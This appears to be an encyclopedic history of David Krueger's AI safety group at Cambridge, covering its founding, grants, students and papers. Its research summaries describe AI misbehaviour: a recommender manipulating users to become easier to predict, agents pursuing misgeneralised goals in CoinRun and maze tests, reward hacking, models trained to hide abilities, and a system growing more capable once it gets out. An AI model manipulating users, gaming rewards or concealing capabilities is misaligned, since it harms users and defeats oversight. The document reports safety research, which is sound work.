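# The Krueger AI Safety Lab at Cambridge: founding, growth and history

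## Why David Krueger set up an AI safety group in a university (to June 2021)

The Krueger AI Safety Lab (KASL) was a research group at the University of Cambridge. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, led it from 2021 until 2024, when he left for a post in Montreal. The group was part of the Computational and Biological Learning Lab (CBL), a larger machine learning and neuroscience laboratory in the university's Department of Engineering. It was using the name KASL by January 2024. Its members worked on deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, and on how such networks go wrong.

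The group's main subject was AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. In his doctoral thesis, *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning* (2021), Krueger used the term narrowly to mean getting a single system to do what a single user wants, and set aside the question of whose wishes should count. He came to the subject through existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Much of the early money and staff for AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their resources. Krueger wanted a university job mostly for the sake of field-building, which is work that brings more people and institutions into a research field, as opposed to work that produces results in it.

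### From Montreal to DeepMind

In 2012 Krueger watched online lectures by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and concluded that deep learning might produce superintelligent AI within a few decades. He went to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but found that hardly anyone had considered the question. He said that extinction was a taboo topic and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

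Krueger gave that account as a campaigner, a decade after the events, but he had described something similar while still a student. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) tried to explain why there was so little technical writing on existential risk from AI. They wrote that computer scientists were not in the habit of discussing in print the harm their inventions might do, and that the subject's association with science fiction put some academics off.

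Krueger trained from 2013 to 2021 at Mila, the Quebec AI research institute, with Bengio, Roland Memisevic and Aaron Courville. In 2018 he interned under Jan Leike on the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Two of his best-known early papers date from that internship.

The first, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), addressed the problem that most useful tasks come without a score for a machine to maximise. It proposed learning the score from a user's feedback. The user gives feedback on what an AI agent does, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent is trained to score well according to the reward model. For tasks too complex for a person to judge unaided, agents from an earlier round help the user evaluate the next one, so the method is called recursive reward modelling. It assumes that judging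 an outcome is easier than producing it, and the paper did not present it as a finished plan. Krueger said the part he was proud of was the discussion of trust. He thought that even with a perfect way of telling a powerful system what to do, deploying it would be irresponsible without good grounds for believing that the method had worked.

He also began the second paper at DeepMind. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender system whose operators judge it by how well it predicts clicks. The system can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. In small test environments, ordinary learning algorithms did not use the second method. When the researchers added an outer loop that copied the best-performing learners and discarded the worst, the systems could start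 using it, even though the measure of success stayed the same. The researchers tried to prevent this by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the small tests but failed in a simulated news recommender.

ARCHES was the broadest of these works. Critch and Krueger went through 29 research directions and considered how each might lower the risk of human extinction and what harm it might do. Much of the paper is about situations with many AI systems and many people in charge of them. Krueger later explained this focus by imagining that everyone woke up tomorrow a million times smarter, as if each person had a perfectly obedient superintelligence. The institutions that restrain destructive competition might not last long, since people would quickly find ways round them. If that is right, solving alignment for one user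 and one machine leaves much of the danger in place.

Risk Extrapolation (REx) had a more conventional aim. It trains a model to make errors of similar size across several different environments, in the hope that the model will still perform well when conditions shift further. On a standard set of benchmarks it did about as well as ordinary training. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report listed REx among Krueger's contributions to safety. Krueger wrote that reducing existential risk was not his main reason for choosing REx or the other three articles in his thesis, though in retrospect he thought all four probably made some progress on alignment.

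By 2021, he had a respectable record in technical safety research but doubted that it could do much alone. In his statement for the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* profile, he called AI risk a global coordination problem in which technical work was unlikely to be decisive. He was blunter in a January 2023 interview, *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, saying he did not expect alignment methods ever to reach the standard that existential safety demands. People would therefore have to agree at some point not to build or deploy certain systems, he said, and such an agreement would need the support of many academics who were not yet convinced. He made both statements after taking the Cambridge job, but they fit the reasons he gave when he took it.

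### The case for academia

Krueger gave those reasons in March 2021 in *AI x-risk reduction: why I chose academia over industry*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. By then he had the Cambridge offer and had leaned towards academia for more than three years. He thought the usual reasons for joining a company were good but far from conclusive: more resources, fewer duties besides research, and a chance to influence decisions in the places most likely to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities.

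His first argument concerned mentorship. He guessed that an academic can produce about ten new researchers in five years, and someone in industry about three, but he did not explain how he reached either number. The argument relies heavily on his claim that the growth is exponential, which assumes that trainees go on to train others. If they all do so at their mentor's rate, the academic's trainees add 100 people in the second five years and the industry scientist's add nine. If the academic's ten students all take industry jobs, they add 30 instead of 100. That is still well above nine, but the lead takes ten years to build.

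A contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, doubted the premise. The commenter argued that good research makes a field grow by opening up problems for others to work on, and that students can get mentorship from any decent doctoral programme. Early research may also matter more than late research, which favours whichever setting lets a person work faster. Krueger's reply addressed other points but not these. Adam Gleave, who wrote the Long-Term Future Fund assessment of Krueger, partly supported Krueger's view. He estimated that graduates of a safety-focused lab would save six months to a year of reading and sorting out their thinking before they could do useful safety work. This is a real but modest gain per student, and Gleave also warned that mentors might soon stop being scarce, since more senior safety researchers were looking for faculty jobs.

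Krueger's next reason was personal fit. He did not much like coding and did not consider himself a theoretician. He described himself as an extrovert with far more ideas than he could pursue alone. He said he would happily spend most of his time managing, writing and giving talks, and that he disliked the idea of having a boss. The newsletter contributor set these reasons aside because they don't help anyone else decide what to do.

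He then argued that a professor is better placed to speak out. A tenure-track job at a top-20 university carries more status than a research scientist's job at a company, and many academics suspect employees of large technology firms of being shills. He thought no company had made a credible enough commitment to reducing existential risk. He also thought radical governance measures, and political activism in alliance with critics of the industry, were likely to be necessary, but companies tolerate little outspoken advocacy from their staff and would probably resist any regulation that threatened their business. Tenure also offers much better job security. The same newsletter contributor was unsure that radical measures would prove necessary but found the argument about speaking out, which depends least on guesses about numbers, the most persuasive part of the post.

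Krueger thought the choice between academia and industry depended mainly on when AGI would arrive. If it were very close, a professor's students would graduate too late to matter. He thought academia started to look clearly better once AGI was five to ten years away, so a person would have to be quite confident that it would come sooner to prefer industry. He was pessimistic about humanity's chances if it did come that soon, and said it might make sense to plan for a world in which AGI was at least a decade away. When a reader asked whether the threshold was more like ten to fifteen years for someone just starting a doctorate, Krueger said yes.

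The same reader asked whether a person inside the project that eventually builds transformative AI would have more influence than a professor outside it. Krueger agreed that they would, but said it is hard to know in advance which project will build it.

Computing power was the harder problem. A commenter pointed to natural language processing, where many researchers believed that industry had produced almost all the important work of the previous three years. Safety research had the same problem. Debate, for example, a proposal in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, is hard to test without a good language model. A safety-minded professor might have an effect only through students who left for company labs. Krueger suggested finding partners in industry or campaigning for large public funding. He was also more optimistic than most about toy problems. He thought scaling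 laws, which describe how performance grows with model size, would probably help too, presumably because they let researchers extrapolate from small models to large ones.

The objection has held up better than the answer to it. By 2025, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, training a frontier model took more than 100,000 specialised chips called GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars. Krueger told the publication that many researchers felt they had to be in industry to work on the most advanced models. But the objection applies to what a professor can discover, and much less to the arguments from mentorship and advocacy, which were the ones Krueger relied on. He wrote that all the technical research he could imagine doing himself would have "a fairly marginal impact", and that most people could probably do more good through their influence on others.

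Some readers questioned how likely anyone was to get such a job. One noted that a tenure-track post at a top-20 university is very hard to win, and that a research scientist's post seems easier to get. Another replied that Krueger already had his offer, and that a candidate who fails can usually move to industry with little lost. Krueger said he had been ready to go anywhere in the world and would have reconsidered academia only if he could not get into a university in roughly the top 50 to 100. He also amended the post's claim that his arguments generally came out stronger than those of the people he debated. He now said that people tended on average to move towards his view, and admitted that he offered no evidence for this. In September 2022, a year into the job, he reassessed the whole question.

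### The job at Cambridge

Very few universities had a group like the one Krueger had in mind. The best known was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. Gleave, writing for the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021, considered it the only academic lab with a critical mass of people in technical AI safety, though a handful of others were at an early stage. Most doctoral students who cared about the subject ended up in groups that worked on something else. Gleave had advised applicants to prioritise a programme's quality over the freedom to work on safety, and he hoped that new labs would mean later students didn't have to choose. He saw a larger but less certain benefit in reaching people outside effective altruism, since a professor can recruit students with little exposure to safety and change the minds of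 senior colleagues. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *David Krueger* page, by the same team of grantmakers, describes the group as one of the first independent alignment groups in Europe. Both descriptions come from people explaining why they gave Krueger money, but no other list of university groups from the time contradicts them.

CBL suited him reasonably well. Gleave rated Cambridge among the best universities in the world for Bayesian machine learning, a family of methods that track a model's uncertainty. Half of Krueger's thesis dealt with Bayesian deep learning and related techniques. Gleave would have been more excited by a lab at Stanford or MIT.

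An assistant professor at CBL runs a small group within the larger laboratory. Krueger could choose his doctoral students, decide with them what to work on, and raise money in his own name, without needing a manager to approve the research topic. But the job did not come with money for the students' stipends or with enough computers. Scholarships for international students in Britain were limited, and Krueger's offer had arrived after many of that year's funding deadlines. CBL had around two GPUs per student, spread across many small servers and workstations, and a student there told Gleave that the shortage restricted which experiments people could run and wasted their time. The first outside grants went towards stipends and computers.

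The appointment was settled by early 2021. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund dates its award for the new group to 15 February, a few weeks before Krueger's post. He took up the position in June 2021. His CV places it in the Department of Engineering, and the web pages that put him in Computer Science are wrong. He had not yet finished his doctorate. His thesis is dated December 2021, and his degree at the Université de Montréal was formally completed in June 2022, when he was already supervising doctoral students.

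## The grants that paid for the group (2021 to 2022)

Krueger's CV lists four grants from his years at Cambridge, worth a total of $2.33 million. Nearly all of the money came from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype. The first grant came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a much smaller funder within the effective altruism movement.

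### The first $200,000

In February 2021, the LTFF awarded Krueger up to $200,000 for doctoral students and computers, the second-largest of the 27 grants in that round. The largest, $250,000, paid for Amon Elders to do a doctorate focused on AI safety. If a foreign student's doctorate cost roughly that much, Krueger's grant would not have covered even one in full, even if he had spent nothing on computers.

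Adam Gleave argued for the grant on the general grounds that the field needed more academic labs, both to train students in safety and to reach researchers outside effective altruism. But he did not want to fund such labs indiscriminately, because he thought most of the best academic AI research came from about 20 universities. He expected a lab anywhere else to attract much weaker doctoral applicants and have less influence on the field. He considered Cambridge one of those 20 or so universities, and also counted its strong mathematics and computer science departments in its favour.

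The timing also mattered because Krueger's applicants had missed many of that year's scholarship deadlines. Waiting for the next round could mean a year's delay, as it would have for Elders, whose case Gleave assessed in the same grant round. Elders needed his own funding to secure an offer because Britain had little doctoral funding for foreigners after Brexit.

Gleave was often reluctant to fund doctorates. Good candidates can usually find money elsewhere, so he expected LTFF applicants to be disproportionately people whom other funders had turned down. He thought this worry was much weaker for Elders, who was ineligible for most other funding. The same reasoning applies to Krueger's applicants, though Gleave did not explicitly extend it to them. He looked through a list of them and found several who seemed strong.

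The money was also for computing, to ease the shortage of GPUs at CBL. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund later reported that there were fewer than two GPUs per group member, none of them state of the art. The title of the fund's account of the grant mentions only computing, but Gleave's 2021 description also includes researchers' salaries.

The main risk Gleave saw in an unrestricted grant was that Krueger might spend it on a student the LTFF would never have chosen. But the lack of restrictions would let Krueger make quick offers to students who faced short deadlines from rival universities. Krueger also had every reason to recruit well, and Gleave was not sure the LTFF would be any better at judging his applicants. Gleave concluded that these considerations strongly favoured giving the money without conditions.

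Gleave's second worry was that mentors might stop being scarce, which would make Krueger's lab matter less. He had a rough impression that growth in the number of doctoral candidates was slowing. He therefore considered a pessimistic case that counted only the grant's short-term effects, before the supply of mentors caught up, and decided that the grant still "(barely)" cleared the bar. He was more positive about the grant overall, and the LTFF named it one of the three highlights of its report.

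The AI Risk Mitigation Fund later credited the grant with supporting work that led to a number of technical safety publications "widely regarded as pioneering". Gleave had hoped mainly for trained researchers and changed minds, which a count of papers doesn't measure. The fund was also assessing its own team's decision, because it launched in December 2023 as a spin-off of the LTFF and the same team had made the grant. Its *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI* page lists Krueger among past grantees, many of whom the team was proud to have backed early.

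The LTFF's $200,000 was less than a tenth of what Krueger raised for the group, so it is hard to credit it with any particular paper. Its advantage was that it came before the larger grants, while he was trying to recruit students.

### Tallinn's million dollars

Tallinn gave far more. He was an early investor in DeepMind, and according to Fortune (2020), that investment led him to fear that superhuman AI might destroy humanity. He had also co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). He makes many of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends projects to a small number of wealthy donors.

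The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $1,000,000 from Jaan Tallinn for Krueger's research group. The money went through Cambridge in America, the university's fundraising charity in the United States. Its stated purpose was general support rather than a particular project. Only three grants in the round were larger. CSER received $145,000 for general support, and Andrew Critch, Krueger's co-author on ARCHES, received $898,000 for his work at Berkeley. Tallinn put his grants for the whole year at $22 million in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*.

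SFF did not publish its reasons for backing Krueger, but it explained how it divided the money. Six recommenders each estimated, for every applicant, how much good a further dollar would do at each level of funding. They revised these estimates as they discussed the applications. The donors made similar estimates of how far they wanted to defer to each recommender. SFF's software used both sets of estimates to simulate different ways of dividing the money, and the donors could adjust the final result.

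SFF designed this system to favour projects that excited at least one recommender over projects that every recommender quite liked. Each recommender could also veto SFF's endorsement of a grant. A large award is therefore weak evidence of the six recommenders' average opinion. Krueger's group may have needed only one or two enthusiasts, provided that nobody else objected strongly.

Krueger's CV gives $880,000 for this grant, $120,000 less than the $1,000,000 SFF announced. The difference is probably a repayment to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had expected SFF to want to support Krueger too and thought it fair to share the cost. The LTFF had therefore arranged to receive the first $120,000 of any SFF money for him. SFF's announcement does not mention the repayment, so this explanation is an inference from the arrangement and the exact match between the amounts.

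The two grants as announced add up to $1.2 million, but Krueger would have had $1.08 million from them because SFF's support replaced part of the LTFF's contribution.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy made its first grant in April 2021, recommending $250,000 over four years for Krueger's machine learning research, again through Cambridge in America. Daniel Dewey investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. The organization categorized it under potential risks from advanced AI but published no assessment comparable to Gleave's. The four-year term would have run into 2025, after Krueger had left Cambridge.

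The CV lists a second Open Philanthropy grant, of $1,000,000, in 2022. It probably came from a programme for alignment projects that work with deep learning systems. Open Philanthropy invited applications for the programme and dated the awards to April 2022. Good Ventures, the foundation that has supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists Krueger as one of eight researchers under the heading of truthful and honest AI in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. The others include Dylan Hadfield-Menell at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Dan Klein at Berkeley.

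However, an earlier version of the list, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, does not include Krueger. It gives a total of $14,459,002. The Good Ventures version gives $16,604,737, a figure last updated in May 2025. It adds four names, including Krueger's, and omits four from the earlier version.

The total rose by about $2.15 million between the two versions, enough to include a $1,000,000 grant to Krueger. Neither version gives individual amounts. A grant of that size would be above the programme's average of just under $700,000 ($16.6 million divided among 24 named recipients), but it is plausible. The funder and year also match the CV, so the two entries very likely describe the same grant. If they do, Open Philanthropy made the award in 2022 and added Krueger to the public list afterwards.

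In April 2022, Open Philanthropy also recommended $40,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an American charity, for its collaboration with Krueger. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — David Krueger Collaboration* lists that amount, but Open Philanthropy later put the grant at $140,050, after an update in August 2023. According to Open Philanthropy's description of a later grant, in Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program*, BERI offers university researchers services that they would struggle to get through normal university channels. Such help could be worth more than its cost to a new professor trying to hire people and buy equipment. The grant does not appear on Krueger's CV, presumably because the money went to BERI rather than him.

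### What the money adds up to

The four grants on the CV total $2,330,000. The last column below shows what each funder would have paid in the end if the LTFF did get its $120,000 back.

| Funder | Date | Announced | On the CV | Final cost to funder |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long-Term Future Fund | February 2021 | Up to $200,000 | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | First half of 2021 | $1,000,000 | $880,000 | $1,000,000 |
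| Open Philanthropy | April 2021 | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | 2022 | No individual amount | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total | | | $2,330,000 | $2,330,000 |

The CV total omits the BERI grant and any awards made directly to students, such as $85,530 from the LTFF to Dmitrii Krasheninnikov. Adding the BERI grant and Krasheninnikov's award would bring the total to about $2.56 million. That figure still excludes scholarships that students won and whatever Cambridge contributed, including Krueger's salary.

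The sum was substantial for a new academic group but would not have supported a very large one. Krueger had seven doctoral students by January 2023. If each had cost as much as Elders, together they would have cost $1.75 million, three quarters of the total on the CV. Students with scholarships would have cost him less, but most of the money could still easily have gone on people, leaving a modest amount for computers.

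### Reliance on two donors

On these figures, Open Philanthropy supplied about 54% of the money, Tallinn 43% and the LTFF 3%. None of the four grants came from a government research council or a technology company.

The LTFF also received money from the larger donors. Its next payout report, *July 2021* by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, records $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), in the same round that supported Krueger. SFF's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists another $1,417,000 from him for the LTFF, about as much as the LTFF spent in all of 2020. In the LTFF's *December 2021* report, its managers guessed that small donors would no longer be enough and that they would rely mainly on larger ones.

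Some people also worked for more than one funder. Oliver Habryka was a manager at the LTFF and one of SFF's recommenders, and Asya Bergal chaired the LTFF while employed by Open Philanthropy. Bergal and colleagues warned that LTFF support should not be taken as a sign that Open Philanthropy was more likely to fund someone. But the funders did talk to each other, and in the case of the $120,000 repayment, this directly affected how much Krueger received.

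The grants gave Krueger a good deal of freedom. Gleave had decided against attaching conditions, Tallinn's money was for general support, and Open Philanthropy described its first grant simply as support for machine learning research. As far as the published terms show, Krueger did not have to promise any of them a fixed set of results. That suited how he ran the group. The introduction to *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination* describes him as having no alignment research agenda as such and trying to help his students drive their own work.

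Krueger could recruit students from outside effective altruism, as Gleave hoped, but in 2021 and 2022 he was paying for them with money from people who already shared his worries about AI. The funding therefore did not widen the field's donor base.

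## Students, working methods and research (2021 to 2024)

Krueger started at Cambridge in June 2021 with money for stipends and a list of applicants. By April 2022 he had at least two doctoral students, Lauro Langosco and Usman Anwar. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* page lists both among the eleven fellows for 2022. Langosco had studied mathematics at ETH Zurich. Anwar was interested in how AI agents could learn what people want, especially when several agents act together or people's wishes change over time.

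The fellowships covered much of the cost of Krueger's two students. Open Philanthropy set aside about $1.84 million over five years for the whole class. It paid half for Anwar and four others, and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk, paid the rest. If all eleven fellowships cost the same, each was worth about $216,000, or roughly $430,000 for Krueger's two students. These figures are rough because some fellows were further through their doctorates than others. Adam Gleave, for example, who had assessed Krueger for the Long-Term Future Fund, was in his fifth year at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy also gave Anwar £5,000, then about $6,526, for machine learning research with Krueger.

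Dmitrii Krasheninnikov describes himself as a doctoral student working on AI safety with Krueger and Richard Turner, another Cambridge machine learning professor. Before that he took a master's degree in Amsterdam and spent a year at Sony AI in Zurich. He and Langosco had both worked at CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley.

By January 2023 the group had seven doctoral students, according to *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions* (Trazzi, 2023), the highlights of a podcast interview. Trazzi did not name them. Krueger had guessed that an academic could train ten students in five years. Having seven after nineteen months put him ahead of that pace, though none of them could have finished a doctorate begun under him by then.

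Krueger also sought a postdoctoral researcher. An undated University of Cambridge job notice, *Research Assistant/Associate in Machine Learning (AI Alignment) (Fixed Term)*, describes a research programme called "Deep Learning and AI Alignment", which aimed to better understand how to align AI systems with human preferences, values and intentions. The recruit would work with Krueger, could also work with Turner and other Cambridge professors, and would help supervise students and research assistants. A postdoc could therefore have shared the supervision of seven students, but there is no public record of who got the job.

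### Recruiting people before topics

Krueger told Trazzi that "agenda" was a grandiose word for what someone at his career stage does. When he set up the group, his idea was to bring together talented people who understood machine learning, cared about the alignment problem and were pleasant to work with, and "just see what happens".

This approach suited his case for academia, which relied on trainees who would go on to train others, because someone who will run a lab has to learn how to choose problems. It also meant that the group did not depend on one idea being right. Students could work on a wide range of topics. In 2022 Krasheninnikov was an author of a paper defining reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. By 2024 he was studying whether language models learn to trust more reliable sources, and how well researchers can draw out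 abilities that a model has been trained to hide. Anwar's interests in 2022 included reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does. By 2024, according to the ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* page, he was concentrating on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt.

Students on separate topics, however, cannot easily build on each other's results, and they compete for the same few GPUs. The group also has no stated target that outsiders can judge it against. A more serious problem is that Krueger was selecting people who already cared about alignment, which works against Gleave's hope of reaching students new to the subject. The two students who came through CHAI are consistent with this concern, but they are too few to establish a pattern.

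The group had common interests. Krueger's page at the University of Cambridge lists reward modelling, the alignment of foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks), and how deep learning systems learn and generalise. It also lists preventing the deployment of socially harmful AI and evaluating speculative concerns about more advanced systems, both less common subjects for an engineering department.

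Krueger gave Trazzi an example of a speculative concern he wanted to test. Some people on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many alignment researchers post, assume that a superintelligence could work out what the outside world is like from a few text exchanges and the rounding errors of its own hardware. Krueger doubted it, but thought researchers should find out how much a system can infer from such limited data. He had a related worry that a system might have many good models of how the world could be and lack only the data to choose between them. Such a system would look limited while confined to a narrow task, but could become much more capable very quickly once it got out.

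Krueger doubted that technical work could replace the agreements he wanted on which systems not to build. He thought most of the danger came from trade-offs between safety and performance when companies develop and deploy systems, and that better alignment methods would not eliminate those trade-offs. Krueger (2023) added an economic argument in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk given that December. Safety is expensive, for instance when a human has to stay involved in a system's decisions. It is a common good, so a developer who pays for it gets only part of the benefit and will invest too little.

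### Goal misgeneralisation

The group's best-known early experiment concerned goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The team posted the first version in May 2021, a month before Krueger took up his post, and presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. The code repository's name includes the initials AISC, so the project probably began at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers do safety research in teams. Only two of the six authors, Langosco and Krueger, gave Cambridge as their affiliation.

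The main experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only thing that earns points. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran skilfully to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. It had learned to go right, which had been rewarded in training as much as getting the coin.

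Langosco and colleagues tried to define exactly when an agent is pursuing a wrong goal rather than just making a mistake. They took the path that an agent follows in the new environment and compared two probabilities. The first is the probability that an agent pursuing some goal would follow that path, averaged over many possible goals. The second is the probability that a mechanism with no goal would follow it, averaged over many such mechanisms. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and the first probability is higher on average. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal, which is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that an agent pursuing it would follow the path. The researchers computed these quantities only in a small grid world. For the video games, they relied on a plausible description of the goal the agent seemed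 to be pursuing.

Three other tests varied the kind of mistake:

- In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.
- In a second maze the agent learned to reach a yellow line, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked its way.
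- In a third game the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless.

The second maze is the least clear case, because the training gave no way to tell whether colour or shape mattered. A person given the same training might also choose the gem.

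More varied training helped in CoinRun, where placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. But in the first maze, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region. Varying the training also requires the designers to know which two things the agent might confuse. This is obvious with a coin and a wall, but much less so for a system trained on a large part of the internet.

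*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reproduced the CoinRun result and found that training with coins spread over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reported an agent that learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train in the changed levels without reward. Karim Abdel Sadek, an intern in Krueger's group, later worked on choosing training levels that would reduce the problem, according to the ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows* page.

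### Two hundred research questions

Anwar led the work on *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024). The paper sets out 18 problems and more than 200 research questions, and its main text runs to about 100 pages. The team posted it in April 2024, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it that September.

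Seven of the 18 challenges concern scientific understanding, such as why in-context learning works and how to measure what a model can do. Six concern developers' methods, including fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a model's behaviour), safety evaluations and defences against users trying to get round a model's restrictions. The last five, which are social as well as technical, cover whose values a model should reflect, misuse, trustworthiness, economic disruption and governance. One of the scientific challenges concerns the main theme of Krueger's earlier work with Andrew Critch, that making each AI system safe on its own does not make a group of them safe.

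Anwar and colleagues call a system aligned if it is trying to do what its developer intends, and safe if it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm. An aligned system can therefore be dangerous, either because it is incompetent or because its developer has bad intentions. They use "assurance" for any way of providing evidence that a system is aligned or safe, such as testing its behaviour or showing that its developer followed responsible practices. They prioritised problems that were not speculative and mattered for current or upcoming models. This made the paper easier for sceptical machine learning researchers to accept, but left less room for the more distant dangers that had brought Krueger into the field.

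The paper has 42 authors, with Anwar first and Krueger last. Six authors, including Langosco, gave Cambridge as their affiliation. The 14 people credited after Anwar as major contributors all worked elsewhere, at universities including Harvard and Peking. One was Erik Jenner, who had been in the same fellowship class as Anwar. Another 16 authors, including Krueger and his former teacher Yoshua Bengio, had advisory roles. The paper was only partly the group's own work, but a doctoral student coordinated the 41 other authors, which is good evidence that Krueger let students run large projects.

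The project was also a form of field-building. Its main purpose was to help junior researchers and newcomers find something to work on, and each question was meant to be about the right size for a dissertation. It was also meant to attract people who found the problems interesting but did not care much about safety. The list could reach many more people than Krueger could hire, although it is hard to know how many students took up one of the questions. Later work has answered small parts of it. In 2025, for example, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger found that a language model's internal activity reflects the order in which it learned things.

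### Academia reconsidered

In September 2022, about a year into the job, Krueger published a follow-up to *AI x-risk reduction*, his 2021 case for academia. Since the first piece, he had talked to many people deciding whether to do a doctorate or join a company.

One subject was access to large models. Krueger had the impression that doing many things with a large model was still clunky even inside a company, and that retraining one was very expensive. He also thought that companies favoured large group projects, and assumed that leadership directed them. A DeepMind researcher replied that the first point was mostly false. Large models are awkward for everyone, since they may not fit on a single device, but staff could use tools that colleagues had already written for common tasks. The researcher agreed that retraining was expensive and that projects were larger than in academia, but said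 it was mostly false that leadership directed them. The reply covers only one company, but it came from someone who worked there, while Krueger was speaking as an outsider. It weakens his case on the practical side, because a small university group lacks such shared tools.

Krueger was more confident about research standards. He wrote that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had no established standards of rigour like those of machine learning, and so worked like a poorly functioning social science. He had heard that trends and personalities had too much influence over which research people admired. He argued that work academics considered too strange could still get into academia if researchers approached it with enough technical rigour. That rigour would also make the work much more valuable, because other machine learning researchers could build on it and because researchers without such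 standards have difficulty telling whether they are making progress.

The goal misgeneralisation paper supports him here. Evan Hubinger and Matthew Barnett, two writers on alignment, had suggested the first maze and the game with the keys. Langosco and colleagues turned these suggestions into experiments, and a leading conference accepted the paper. One commenter agreed that people wrongly believe they cannot publish on certain subjects, when they need to put more work into explaining and justifying their claims. But the same commenter thought computer scientists were too dismissive of speculative work, which is a valuable source of ideas even though much of it will be mistaken. Another pointed out that nobody sees the progress lost when demands for rigour cause ideas to be neglected.

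Krueger answered that it is hard to be clear about many things without formal definitions and proofs or careful experiments. He thought LessWrong had endorsed arguments that were wrong because they depended on unstated assumptions, such as that AI systems will be rational agents. Machine learning researchers saw this, he wrote, and concluded that people on the forum were at the peak of "mount stupid", confident despite knowing little. He added that many of the arguments contained an important idea and that rigorous work could fix them. In 2023, according to Transformer, he listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, or were too busy and did not want to.

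The hardest objection came from a commenter who disagreed with Krueger's suggestion of planning for a world in which advanced AI comes late. The commenter argued that if the field kept growing at its current pace, a world with 20 years left before advanced AI might see almost 1,000 times as much total safety work as a world with five, so one person's contribution would count for far more in the five-year world. Allowing for the fact that success is harder in less time, the commenter guessed that work loses about nine tenths of its value for each decade that advanced AI is delayed. Another reader put the loss at a factor of three to five.

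Krueger's choice could still be justified under the larger figure, a factor of ten per decade. That is a factor of about three over five years, roughly the time it takes to train a doctoral student, so his students would together have to do about three times as much good as the research he gave up to train them. With seven students that seems possible, assuming there are five years to spare, and the commenter accepted that very effective field-building might overcome the penalty.

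By 2025, academic attitudes had changed more than academic resources. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, now called AI safety a "super, super hot topic" and said academia was not short of students. But Krueger said some researchers feel their work is less relevant without access to the best models. Transformer found that industry's advantage was partly a matter of perception, since some company employees reported having little more access than academics. From around 2022, companies had also tightened control over what their staff could publish, and a former OpenAI employee said the review process affected which projects people were willing to start. A university group still had the freedom to publish that Krueger had wanted in 2021, but many researchers were prepared to give it up.

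## The named lab, its place in Cambridge and the move to Montreal (2023 to 2026)

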